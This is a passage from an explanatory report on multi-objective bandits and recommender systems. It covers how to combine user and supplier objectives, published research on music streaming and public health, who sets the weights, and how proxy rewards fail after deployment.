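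A bandit can find this mixture by using a weighted sum in which the team raises the weight on supplier income whenever average income is below the floor and lowers it whenever average income is above. Once the weight passes 0.5, the bandit switches to the album, income rises, and the weight starts to fall. With small adjustments, the weight stays close to 0.5 and average income approaches the floor. The weight also gives the number of active days lost per dollar added to the floor, so raising the floor by $0.01 reduces active days by 0.005 per showing. The team can use this figure to decide whether the floor is worth having.

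A floor doesn't require the team to compare the parties' gains, but under a floor, a shortfall of one cent is unacceptable and income above the minimum counts for nothing. It therefore suits cases where there is an actual minimum obligation. Jannach mentions job sites that may have to show each paid advertisement to a minimum number of relevant people. This obligation needs a separate floor for each advertiser, because the average can meet the minimum while some advertisers get almost nothing. A floor can also be impossible to meet. The app could not meet a floor above $0.10, because no mixture of its four arms yields more than that.

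### Maximin and the Nash product

Maximin looks only at whichever objective is doing worst:

maximise min(active days / 0.10, supplier income / 0.10).

The podcast scores 0.2, the album 0.6 and the playlist 0.65, so the playlist is the best single arm. Showing the podcast a third of the time and the album two thirds does better, because both objectives then reach 0.73 of their best values.

This rule requires comparing levels of well-being. It treats 65 percent of the best available supplier income as equivalent to 65 percent of the best available gain in active days, and no data can establish that. The percentages also depend on which arms are available. If the app adds a fundraising stream that brings suppliers $0.20 but adds only 0.01 active days, the best supplier income doubles, so the playlist's score falls to 0.325 and the album's to 0.5. The new arm scores only 0.1, but adding it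 changes the best single arm from the playlist to the album.

Maximin makes more sense when the objectives are the same measurement for different groups, such as the share of a video that younger and older users watch. It protects the worst-off group, but it does so no matter how much the others lose. For example, it ranks 0.66 for both groups above 0.65 for one and 1 for the other.

The Nash product comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. It multiplies the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement:

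maximise (active days − d₁) × (supplier income − d₂).

If the alternative is an empty slot, d₁ and d₂ are both zero. The Nash products are 0.002 for the podcast, 0.006 for the album and about 0.0049 for the playlist, so the album has the highest, and no mixture exceeds it. Replacing 1 percent of album showings with the podcast would raise active days by 0.67 percent but reduce supplier income by 0.8 percent, and a small change lowers the Nash product when the percentage loss exceeds the percentage gain.

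With this rule, the team doesn't need to know what an active day is worth in dollars. Measuring income in cents would multiply every product by 100 and leave the ranking the same. The result does depend on the choice of d₁ and d₂. Suppose the app currently chooses among the four arms at random, and the team uses the resulting averages, 0.06375 active days and $0.04625, as the starting point. The podcast would then leave suppliers worse off, and the album would leave listeners worse off. The playlist is the only single arm that benefits both, and the best mixture is about 38 percent podcast and 62 percent album.

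The Nash product is therefore most useful when the parties' gains are hard to compare but it is clear what each party would have without the platform. For a musician, that might be the income they could earn from the same work elsewhere.

### The generalised Gini index

Maximin ignores every objective except the worst. The generalised Gini index gives the worst objective the most weight but still counts the others:

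f(z) = Σ_i w_i z_i↑,

where z₁↑ is the lowest score, z₂↑ the next lowest, and so on, and the weights never increase along the list. An objective's weight depends on how well it is doing, so the formula doesn't favour suppliers or listeners by name. If the weights strictly decrease, moving some of the gain from a high-scoring objective to a low-scoring one raises the index, provided that their order stays the same. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle.

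A rule can give the lower score weight 1 and the higher score weight g. This is maximin when g is 0 and an equally weighted sum when g is 1. Among single arms, the playlist scores highest when g is below 0.2 and the album when g is above 0.2. At g = 0.25, for example, the album scores 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.85 and the playlist 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.8375. If arms can be mixed, one third podcast and two thirds album is best for any g below 0.5, and the album alone is best above that.

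The index requires more comparison between parties than maximin does, because the team has to know how much a gain to one party is worth relative to a gain to another, as well as which party is worse off. It is therefore a good choice when the scores are on a common scale and the team wants to help the party that is behind without ignoring the others.

Redundant metrics can distort the result. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the album scores 1.10 and the playlist 1.025. If the team adds a second user metric that always has the same score as active days, and extends the weights to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the album scores 1.15 and the playlist about 1.21, so the playlist wins. Neither option's effect on listeners or suppliers has changed, but the listeners' interests now count twice. A team that wants to balance stakeholders should therefore combine each party's metrics into one score before it applies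 the index.

### Strict priority

A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, uses the second objective only to break ties on the first. The app shows the podcast if active days come first and the album if supplier income comes first. To compare the parties, the designer only has to decide who comes first, but putting active days first implies that no amount of supplier income could justify losing even a tiny fraction of an active day.

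Two estimated averages are almost never exactly equal, so the second objective would have almost no influence. The team can solve this by setting a tolerance. If it treats arms within 0.03 active days of the best as tied, the podcast and the playlist tie, and the app shows the playlist because it brings suppliers more income. *Multi-objective Contextual Multi-armed Bandit with a Dominant Objective* (2017) studies bandits in which one objective has priority.

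Strict priority is best for requirements that an option either meets or doesn't, such as a safety rule in a health app. For quantities that vary continuously, like income and active days, a floor is usually closer to what the team wants.

### How a bandit learns a mixture

Several of these rules favour a mixture of arms, but an ordinary bandit that scores each arm separately won't find it. Under maximin, it would score the playlist 0.65 and show it every time. To find the better mixture, the bandit has to apply the rule to its average results over many rounds.

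Do, Dohmatob and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual bandits with concave rewards, and an application to fair ranking*, show how to do this with an ordinary bandit algorithm. Let f be the combination rule and ŝ the list of average rewards so far. The reward in each round is

Σ_j (∂f/∂z_j at ŝ) × r_j,

where r_j is the result on objective j. The derivative measures how much a small gain on that objective would raise the overall score, so each objective's weight depends on the results so far. With maximin in the invented app, the weight goes to active days when they are behind, and the bandit shows the podcast. When supplier income is behind, it shows the album. The averages settle at one third podcast and two thirds album. Because the minimum has no derivative where the two scores are equal, Do and colleagues use a smoothed version of such rules.

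The method works for any concave f that doesn't change too steeply. Roughly, a concave rule gives a mixture at least the average of its parts' scores. Weighted sums, maximin and the generalised Gini index are all concave. With a suitable bandit algorithm, the bound on the gap between the best possible score and the achieved one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds therefore reduces the bound to about a tenth.

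Do and colleagues also apply the method to ranking, where it can share exposure among individual suppliers. Their objective is user utility minus β times the inequality of exposure between items, so a larger β puts more weight on equality. In a simulation with the 50 most active users and 50 most played items from the music site Last.fm, the algorithm filled ten slots per round. After five million rounds, it had equalized exposure with little loss of user utility. At every level of inequality, user utility was much higher than with a method that guaranteed each item a minimum share of showings. Equal exposure may reduce user utility much less with only 50 popular items than it would in a catalogue of millions.

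### Pareto regret

Bandit theorists often avoid choosing a combination rule and ask only that the algorithm stop picking dominated arms. They measure this with Pareto regret. An arm's Pareto gap is the smallest amount that would have to be added to all its objectives before no other arm dominated it:

Δ_a = max_b min_j (μ_b,j − μ_a,j), or 0 if this is negative,

where μ_a,j is the average result of arm a on objective j. Pareto regret is the sum of these gaps over all rounds. On the scale where the best value of each objective is 1, the viral clip scores 0.2 and 0. The playlist beats it by 0.55 on active days and 0.65 on supplier income, so the clip's gap is at least 0.55. The podcast and the album each beat it by less on one of the objectives, so 0.55 is the answer. The other three arms have no gap.

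A bandit that always shows the podcast therefore has zero Pareto regret, and so does one that always shows the album. Low Pareto regret means that the bandit rarely shows an arm that is worse for everyone than some other arm, but it doesn't measure how the bandit divides the benefits. A bandit with low Pareto regret can even keep showing the playlist, because the definition compares each arm only with other single arms.

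This makes the problem easier than it looks. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Generalized Linear Bandits*, give an algorithm for contextual bandits whose Pareto regret grows in proportion to d√T, where d is the number of context features. This matches the best rate for a single objective. Guan and Xu (2026), in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?*, answer their title's question with a no for bandits without context, at least as far as Pareto regret is concerned. Their algorithm has regret of at most the order of

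K log T / g,

where K is the number of arms. To find g, take the best arm's lead over the runner-up on each objective, then use the largest of these leads.

The algorithm achieves this by exploring only until there is strong evidence that one arm is the best on any single objective, then showing that arm for ever. In the invented app, the podcast leads by 0.25 on active days and the album leads by 0.35 on supplier income. The algorithm would therefore usually settle on the album because its lead is larger, which is a poor reason to choose suppliers over listeners.

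Guan and Xu tested their new algorithm on ten arms at a time from two public datasets, one of Spotify tracks grouped by genre and one of short videos rated by how long different groups of users watched them. In one set of Spotify tests, the algorithm's average Pareto regret over a million rounds was 0.69, compared with about 1,200 for a bandit based on weighted sums. But its maximin regret was about 80 percent higher than that bandit's. On the maximin measure, it did worse than the weighted-sum bandit in three of the six sets of tests and better in the other three. Guan and Xu conclude that fairness needs its own theory.

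### Learning the whole Pareto set

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, November 2026) gives a reason to learn about all the Pareto-optimal arms before committing to one. Suppose three arms have average rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). All three are Pareto-optimal, but every weighted sum ranks at least one of the extreme arms above the balanced one. If the team later requires at least 0.3 on both objectives, only the balanced arm qualifies, and a bandit that committed early would have little data on it. A product that can alternate evenly between the extreme arms would average 0.5 on both objectives, so the argument applies mainly where each choice has to be acceptable by itself.

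Elahi and colleagues study two kinds of regret. The first, Pareto-violation regret, counts how often the bandit chooses a dominated arm, however small the gap. They analyse a version of Thompson sampling that draws a plausible set of average rewards, works out which arms would be Pareto-optimal, and picks one of those at random. It also makes some completely random choices, which become rarer over time. Another algorithm, information-directed sampling, weighs the chance of choosing a dominated arm against what the choice would reveal about the Pareto set. Its expected number of dominated choices is at most

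√(8HT/κ).

H measures the initial uncertainty about which arms are Pareto-optimal, and κ measures how well the rewards distinguish one possible Pareto set from another. With four arms, H is at most 2.77. If κ is 0.1, the bound over a million rounds is about 14,900 dominated choices, or 1.5 percent of rounds. If κ is 0.01, the bound is about 47,100, or 4.7 percent.

Some dominated choices are unavoidable. For any κ up to 1/8, Elahi and colleagues construct a problem with two arms in which every algorithm makes at least min(T, 1/κ)/32 dominated choices on average. When two arms are nearly identical, it takes a long time to find out whether one dominates the other. But choosing the wrong one then does little harm, so a product team will usually care more about the size of the gaps between arms than about the number of dominated choices.

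The second kind is the Pareto regret defined above. Elahi and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling keeps it close to √T for standard models, even without the extra random choices. They also show why a bandit shouldn't just average over its uncertainty. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. In one, the first arm yields (1, 3) and the second yields (3, 1), and in the other these are reversed. A third arm always yields (2.2, 2.2). All three arms are Pareto-optimal in both cases. But the first two each average (2, 2), so a team that looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that the third arm dominates them.

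These results assume that the bandit receives a value for every objective after each choice. In the audio app, the bandit would need a proxy for active days, so the guarantees would apply only to the proxy.

### A multi-objective bandit for music streaming

Rishabh Mehrotra, Niannan Xue and Mounia Lalmas applied the generalised Gini index to music recommendations at Spotify in 2020. Their work built on *Multi-objective Bandits* (2017), which used the index for bandits without context. According to Mehrotra and Carterette's presentation, the algorithm uses regularised linear regression to predict each arm's result on every objective from the context. It then computes a probability for each arm and draws an arm at random according to those probabilities, which lets it learn a mixture of arms.

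The first experiment used four measures of user behaviour: clicks, streaming time, the number of songs played and "business streams". The multi-objective bandit did better on each measure than a bandit trained on that measure alone. This couldn't happen if both bandits started with the true averages, because no policy can get more clicks than the one that maximises clicks. The advantage must come from learning, probably because several noisy proxies together indicate a good recommendation more reliably than one does.

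The second experiment added an objective, such as exposure by gender, that competed with these measures. The bandit improved it significantly without any loss on the user measures. Mehrotra and Carterette conclude that balancing stakeholders is not necessarily zero-sum. That is plausible when the existing policy is inefficient or when many recommendations suit a listener almost equally well. In the invented app, replacing the viral clip with any other arm helps both listeners and suppliers. Once the app shows the podcast to everyone, however, any further gain for suppliers reduces active days. Finding no trade-off in one experiment therefore doesn't rule one out in the next.

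In a third comparison, the algorithm did better than a simpler multi-objective bandit that explored by occasionally choosing at random. The presentation reports the direction of all these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how much suppliers could gain in practice.

Do and colleagues later repeated the simulated part of this work with 50 arms and either 5 or 20 objectives. The worst-performing objective had the largest weight, and the weights halved from each objective to the next. Over 100 repetitions, their algorithm performed about as well as the Spotify one, and both stabilized after roughly 100 rounds. The main improvement is theoretical, a regret guarantee that the Spotify algorithm lacks. The test was also easy, because the bandits needed very little exploration.

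A patent from January 2023, *Systems and methods for selecting content*, describes a similar design for choosing playlists. The design combines user objectives, such as clicks and streams, with another party's objectives, such as diversity or promotion, and picks a playlist at random with probabilities based on the scores. The two sets of objectives must be negatively correlated, so the patent covers cases where they conflict. The patent isn't evidence that a service uses the design or that artists benefit from it.

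Later systems have focused on varying the balance by situation. Some playlists are meant to introduce new artists and others to play familiar hits, so a single trade-off for all of them would make little sense. Bugliarello and colleagues' model, which orders tracks and is not a bandit, lets Spotify's designers adjust the trade-off when they generate a playlist, without retraining. Compared with existing methods, it improved results for artists and the platform in experiments without reducing user satisfaction.

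Bandits can also learn the balance from context. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a bandit that chooses the mix of music and podcasts on Spotify's home page. In offline and live tests, the bandit did better than methods that relied on a listener's past preferences or on fixed targets set by the business. *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but lets the weights vary with the situation. In the audio app, w might be 0.7 on a weekend evening and 0.3 on a weekday morning. The local album would then get the slot in the evening but not in the morning, and the team would have to explain to the musicians why a dollar of their income counts for less on weekday mornings.

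## Setting the weights, and who gets to set them

The musicians might also ask who chose 0.7 and 0.3. Someone has to choose the weights in any weighted sum, and some choices are easier to defend than others. The team behind the invented audio app can learn from data how many active days a finished item is worth compared with a click, but not how many active days to give up for a dollar of supplier income.

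### Choosing and tuning by hand

At most platforms, employees choose the weights. Milli, Pierson and Garg explain in *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) that staff rely on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. According to leaked documents, TikTok's score was a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected playing time. Staff can understand and adjust a formula this simple.

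Poorly chosen weights can do a lot of damage. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry", it gave each of them five times the weight of a like. Internal evidence later showed that the high weight on angry reactions led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. Weights also affect what people produce. According to leaked Facebook research, political parties in the European Union felt that a change to the algorithm had forced them to post more negatively.

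Online experiments can catch some of these mistakes, but they are a slow way to search for good weights. At the social media company ShareChat, staff first looked for the weights that correlated best with retention in past data, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of A/B tests. The company's ranking model predicts nine kinds of behaviour. Five candidate values for each of nine weights would give almost two million combinations, and a team can test very few of them.

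### Letting a bandit choose the weights

In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Olivier Jeunen and colleagues at ShareChat automate the search by treating the weights themselves as the bandit's action. The ranking model still scores item i for user u as

score(u, i) = Σ_k a_k f_k(u, i),

where f_k is a predicted behaviour, such as a share. But the bandit now picks the whole list of weights, a, and its reward is the north star or a close substitute.

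They randomised the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks, then used off-policy evaluation to estimate how other weights would have performed. No user received exactly the weights being evaluated, so the estimate uses data from users with similar weights and counts closer matches more heavily. Including users from a wider range reduces the noise but adds bias, because those users saw a different ranking.

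With so many possible sets of weights, the one with the highest estimated gain probably got that estimate partly by chance, so the method picks the set with the highest lower confidence limit. For example, it would choose a set with an estimated gain of 1 ± 0.5 percent over one with 2 ± 3 percent, because the lower limits are +0.5 and −1 percent.

This works only if the confidence intervals are wide enough, and standard intervals are too narrow when a few users dominate the estimate. Jeunen and colleagues correct for this by replacing the number of users, N, with

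Ñ = 1 + N(ESS − 1)/ESS.

ESS is the effective sample size, which they estimate as 1 divided by the largest share of the weighted reward that comes from any one user. If one user out of 1,000 accounts for half of the total, ESS is 2 and Ñ is 501, which makes the interval about twice as wide. In simulations, the best version of this correction needed, on average, a sixtieth of the data that standard intervals needed to reach the intended 95 percent coverage.

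Jeunen and colleagues recommend randomising the weights with a normal distribution, which produces more draws near the current weights than a uniform one. If a team draws each of eight weights uniformly from a range around its current value, all eight fall within the middle 80 percent of their ranges in only 17 percent of draws (0.8⁸). Most of the data then comes from fairly extreme combinations, which provide little information about modest changes.

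Retention was too noisy to use as the reward. The intervals for the learned weights included gains of up to 300 percent, which no change to a recommender could produce. Jeunen and colleagues instead used a "learnt reward", a metric they had built from past A/B tests to detect effects on the north star as reliably as possible. They then compared the learned weights with the hand-tuned ones in two 14-day A/B tests. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the change.

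| Metric | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Retention (use of the app the next day) | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The learnt reward rose on both platforms, so the offline estimates got the direction of the change right. Retention rose significantly only on platform B, where each feed had its own weights. Beating weights that staff had already tuned several times is a good result. But returning the next day is a very short-term form of retention, and two weeks is too short to rule out the kind of reversal that Facebook and YouTube saw.

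The method also settles a conflict between stakeholders only if the north star already does. If the audio app's north star is active days, the bandit will learn weights that select the podcast series, without anyone having considered whether suppliers get enough. The team could define the north star as active days plus 0.7 times supplier income, and the bandit would learn to show the local album, but the team would have chosen the 0.7 by hand. The slow policies described earlier, which choose among fast policies trained on different rewards, have the same limitation.

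### Value, noise and manipulation

When every signal is evidence about the same thing, such as how much a user values an item, there is a better answer than trial and error. Milli and colleagues model a recommender that ranks two items from competing producers, one of which the user would value more on reflection. Three properties of each behaviour matter:

- Value-faithfulness, VF_j, is how much more likely the user is to show behaviour j towards the better item.
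- Noise, σ_j², is the variance of the system's predictions of that behaviour.
- Strategy-robustness, A_j, measures how costly it is for a producer to induce the behaviour without improving the item.

The weights that most often put the better item first are proportional to

VF_j / σ_j².

Suppose, as an invented example, that finishes have a value-faithfulness of 0.4 and a noise variance of 0.8, while clicks have 0.2 and 0.1. The ratios are 0.5 for finishes and 2 for clicks, so clicks should get four times the weight, even though a finish is better evidence of value. The probability of ranking the better item first is

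Φ( Σ_j w_j VF_j / √(2 Σ_j w_j² σ_j²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 71 percent with the best weights. Weighting by value-faithfulness alone, which would give finishes twice the weight of clicks, gives only 65 percent.

In the model, producers respond to the weights by putting effort into manipulating each behaviour j in proportion to w_j/A_j, its weight divided by how hard it is to manipulate. If clicks have four times the weight of finishes and are four times as easy to manipulate, producers put 16 times as much effort into attracting clicks. Manipulation is equally hard for both producers, so they make the same effort and the ranking doesn't change. Users are no worse off, but the producers' effort is wasted.

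Users are therefore best served by weights set without regard to manipulation, while producers do best with weights that favour behaviours that are hard to fake. So users and producers can disagree about the weights even when the reward includes only user behaviour.

The conclusion that manipulation doesn't hurt users would change if effort made items better, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. It would also change if some producers could manipulate more easily than others, as clickbait sites probably can, because those producers would manipulate more and move up the ranking. A team should therefore be wary of signals that are easy to fake, even if it cares only about users.

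Milli and colleagues tested the formula on data from about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They treated a "love" reaction as the standard of value and measured the value-faithfulness of the other five reactions by how strongly each correlated with "love". They then ranked the popular links in each month of 2017 using weights from the previous month. The formula put most weight on "love" and "wow". Its top links had more user value than the top links under Facebook's own weights or under weights based on value-faithfulness alone.

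They also contained less misinformation and came from higher-quality sites. This result is more convincing because fact-checkers and outside experts supplied the quality measures, whereas the value measure is built from the same reactions as the rankings. But no users saw these rankings, so the test can't show how readers or publishers would have responded.

### How much a weight can change

Weights between stakeholders can change a system's behaviour considerably. Liu, Wang and colleagues show this in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026), with a simulated food-court chatbot that recommends two restaurants. QuickBite sells fast food and Thai Spice Garden sells Thai food. The platform decides how strongly the chatbot promotes each one, from 0 to 4, and treats each of the 25 combinations as an arm. It picks the arm that maximises

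w_A × QuickBite's value + w_B × Thai Spice Garden's value + w_U × the user's value.

The platform's interests have no separate term, although the user's value is meant to include the chance that they come back. With both restaurants' weights fixed at 1, the best arm depends on the user's weight as follows.

| User's weight | Promotion of QuickBite | Promotion of Thai Spice Garden | QuickBite's value | Thai Spice Garden's value | User's value |
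|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 52.4 | 73.6 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 63.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 44.2 | 77.2 | 65.6 |

When the user's weight is low, the chatbot promotes both restaurants as hard as it can. Multiplying that weight by 25 raises the user's value by 5.6 points and lowers QuickBite's by 8.2. The best of these three arms changes at user weights of about 0.51 and 1.46, so two reasonable people could easily choose weights that favor different arms.

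The effect on a single conversation can be larger. When the platform promoted only QuickBite, a user who wanted a healthy lunch got glowing praise for the fast-food restaurant's nutrition, and the user's value was 51.7. The value was 72.0 when the platform promoted only Thai Spice Garden and the user got a recommendation for papaya salad and soup.

A language model produced all of these values for five invented users, so differences of a few points may not reflect what real people would prefer. The choice of scale also acts as a hidden weight. Liu and colleagues scored the user's value from 0 to 70, and using a scale of 0 to 100 would have had the same effect as raising the user's weight by 43 percent.

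Some decisions don't depend much on the weights, and a team should find out which. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) reports an evaluation of systems that serve both users and content providers, in which one system came first in every setting as long as users got at least 32.9 percent of the weight. People who would give users 40 percent and people who would give them 90 percent can therefore agree on that system.

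### Asking the people affected

One way to set the weights is to ask the people whose interests they represent. WeBuildAI, a 2019 project led by Min Kyung Lee, did this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes donated food to organisations in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff helped to build models of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the recipients. The system then combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a recipient more points the higher it comes in each ranking. Lee's team found that the process improved procedural fairness and the distribution of donations. A team could choose a bandit's reward in the same way, although WeBuildAI's system was not a bandit.

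Pairwise choices are useful because few people can state an exchange rate directly. In the audio app, someone who prefers the local album to the podcast series accepts a loss of 0.04 active days for an extra $0.08, which implies a w of at least 0.5. A few more comparisons with different amounts would narrow the range.

The team still has to combine the answers into one decision. Suppose three people on a panel have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 3 for w. The average is 1.2, which selects the album, but the median is 0.4, which selects the podcast. The result depends on how the team combines the answers and on how many musicians and listeners it invites. With participation, the operator therefore exercises some of its power through the design of the process.

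### Turning stated priorities into rewards

People could also describe their priorities in words and have a language model write the reward. Researchers have tried this with data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers can phone only a few of the women each week, so ARMMAN uses a restless bandit to choose whom to call. Each woman is an arm whose state can change whether or not she gets a call. The usual reward is 1 for each woman who is listening to the messages and 0 for each who isn't. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), a review of the project, reports that increased engagement led to significant improvements in maternal health behaviours.

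That reward treats all women equally, but health workers may want to prioritise some groups. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets them ask for this in a sentence. A language model picks out the relevant characteristics, such as age or income, and writes several candidate rewards as code. The system trains a policy on each one and simulates which groups would benefit. The language model then compares the results with the request and picks the best candidate as the starting point for another round.

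The researchers tested 16 requests in a simulation based on 7,668 mothers. On a scale where random calls score 0 and a reward they wrote themselves scores 1, the system averaged 0.93. It averaged 0.87 without the simulation feedback, and the usual reward averaged 0.57.

The average doesn't show how much a request leaves open to interpretation. For a request to favour older women, the researchers' reward counted an engaged woman in the oldest group as 2.1 and any other engaged woman as 0.1. In one example, the language model's final version counted them as 1.2 and 1.0. Both rewards favour older women, but the first does so by 21 to 1 and the second by 1.2 to 1. For a request about "technically challenged" women, the researchers meant those who relied on a phone belonging to their husband or family, but the model mostly picked other characteristics. Behari and colleagues accept that ambiguous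 requests may need more human feedback.

Requests that name two groups create a further problem, because calling one woman means not calling another. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that the earlier system sometimes helped one group at the other's expense, or picked a reward that was worse for both groups than another candidate. In their Social Choice Language Model, a language model writes 20 candidate rewards, and a separate adjudicator chooses between them by scoring each one on how well it serves each part of the request. The user decides whether to combine the scores by their sum, their product or the lowest score, much like the rules in the previous section.

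They tested this in simulations with 2,100 women and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The version that scored candidates by simulation beat the earlier system on both total gain and the gain of the group that benefited less, whichever rule the user chose.

The adjudicator can also limit side effects. Prioritising women with low incomes, for example, can take calls away from women with more education. The table gives the results when users also asked the system to leave other groups' outcomes unchanged. The last column shows how far the distribution of benefits shifted among groups that the priorities did not mention, so lower values are better.

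| System | Gain for prioritised groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, priorities only | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Earlier system, with request to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Social Choice Language Model, priorities only | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Social Choice Language Model, with request to avoid side effects | 15.4% | 0.10 |

Asking the language model to avoid side effects achieved little, but measuring them and including them in the choice of reward reduced them by about two thirds. The adjudicator's scores needn't be exact. Verma and colleagues prove that if every score is between α and 1/α times its true value, the chosen reward loses at most a fraction 1 − α² of the best achievable result. With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19 percent.

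These results come from simulations, and Verma and colleagues had to invent the effects of the calls because there were too few real calls to estimate them well. *Decisions and Deployment* lists steering by language model as follow-up research, not as something ARMMAN deployed.

More data about people's priorities may not remove the ambiguity. Kim, Verma and colleagues argue in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) that people judge inconsistently, and that comparing two rewards means predicting the policies they would lead to. They fine-tune a language model to write rewards, but make it cautious about close judgements. If q is the recorded probability that one reward is better than another, and the model already agrees, training uses

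q − √(ρ q(1 − q)),

or zero if this is negative. With ρ = 0.04, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.50, so the model learns almost nothing from it, while 0.95 becomes 0.91. In simulations, the method was more robust to noisy judgements than standard training. It performed about as well as Behari and colleagues' system at a much lower running cost, which matters to non-profits that can't send sensitive data to a large commercial model.

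A language model shouldn't set new weights every time it scores something. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a test in which a model assigned weights to stakeholders for several variants of the same query. The weights should have stayed the same, but with eight stakeholders, changes in them moved the score by an average of 14 percent of its standard deviation, and by more than 38 percent in one case in twenty. It is safer to agree on the weights once and use the model only to estimate how satisfied each party would be.

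### What platforms disclose

Outsiders can't object to weights they don't know about. In 2023 Twitter, now X, published part of its ranking code, along with the weights for ten behaviours. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as 75 retweets.

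These weights are easy to misread because the formula multiplies each one by the predicted probability of the behaviour. Suppose a user has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 percent chance of replying. The like then contributes 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the score and the reply 0.001 × 27 = 0.027, so the two matter about equally. Twitter did not release the data or the trained models, so outsiders couldn't calculate these contributions for real posts.

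Disclosure still helped users in one way. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that users learned they could improve their feeds by marking posts as "not interested", because negative feedback had a high weight. It also warns that people can use published weights to game the ranking, and that the weights are useful only if the company keeps them up to date. Twitter changed the published weights once, soon after the release, but according to Social Media Today it did not keep its promise of continued updates.

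X published the code for a new system on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed. A major update followed on 15 May, according to nisalrenuja's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). The new system uses a model based on xAI's Grok to predict how users will engage with each post, and xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* describes the final score as a weighted combination of those predictions. But Glitchwire's undated article *X Open-Sources Its Algorithm Again* reports that the code leaves out the numerical weights. If so, X has disclosed less about its priorities than it did in 2023, although it has published more of its software.

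Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change the parameters. They don't have to publish code or numerical weights, so a platform can comply without revealing how much user satisfaction it would give up for more advertising revenue.

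### Whether the operator should decide

There are good practical reasons to let the operator set the weights. Only the operator can run the experiments, and it may need to change a weight within days if producers learn to manipulate a signal. A panel that meets twice a year couldn't respond that quickly, and publishing every change would help the manipulators. Milli and colleagues also suggest that staff may be better than automated methods at anticipating manipulation.

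However, the operator is also a stakeholder, and it has little reason to look for harm to people who can't easily leave, such as musicians with no other way to reach listeners. Experiments on individual users can also miss a ranking's influence on what producers make. The political parties described this kind of influence when they complained about Facebook's algorithm.

Choosing a goal can be separated from setting the weights to reach it, because the practical arguments are mostly about how to reach the goal and the objections are about who chooses it. For example, the audio app could show a panel of listeners and musicians that each extra cent of average supplier income means 0.005 fewer active days per showing, and ask them to choose a minimum income between $0.02 and $0.10. The team would publish the minimum and report whether suppliers received it. As long as they did, the team could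 change the weights as often as it liked without publishing them.

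## How a deployed reward fails and how to notice

A reward can pass every test before launch and still fail afterwards, because the bandit gets better at maximising it, other teams start to aim for it, suppliers learn what it favours, and users' tastes change. In the invented audio app, ranking the four arms by finishes gives the same order as ranking them by active days, but the two rankings could differ within a year. Some of these failures don't show up in an ordinary A/B test, so the team needs other checks too.

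### A better model and a worse product

At Netflix, a model with better inputs or a better architecture often scores higher offline but performs the same or worse in an A/B test. Pan and colleagues think the model has really improved and usually blame the proxy reward for the A/B result. Errors in the proxy matter more as models get better at maximising it.

If the audio app still rewards clicks, improving its model can reduce active days. Suppose the current model is so poor that it shows the viral clip and the podcast series equally often. With the figures in the earlier table, each showing then brings an average of 0.24 clicks and 0.06 extra active days. A better model learns that the clip gets more clicks and always shows it. Clicks per showing rise by a quarter, to 0.30, while extra active days fall by two thirds, to 0.02.

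The sign of this failure is an offline score that rises while the north star stays flat or falls. When this happens, Pan and colleagues suggest keeping the new model and adjusting the reward until the online results improve. If the audio app rewarded finishes, for example, the better model would always show the podcast and add 0.10 active days per showing.

Each time a team adjusts the reward and tests it again, the new version may look better by chance. If a team tests ten versions that make no difference, the chance that at least one shows a significant gain at the usual 5 percent level is about 22 percent. The team should therefore confirm the winner in a new test.

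### Proxies that break when teams act on them

The example of notifications sent every seven days to raise day-7 engagement came from a workshop participant and is not a documented incident. Simple arithmetic still shows how badly such a plan could go wrong.

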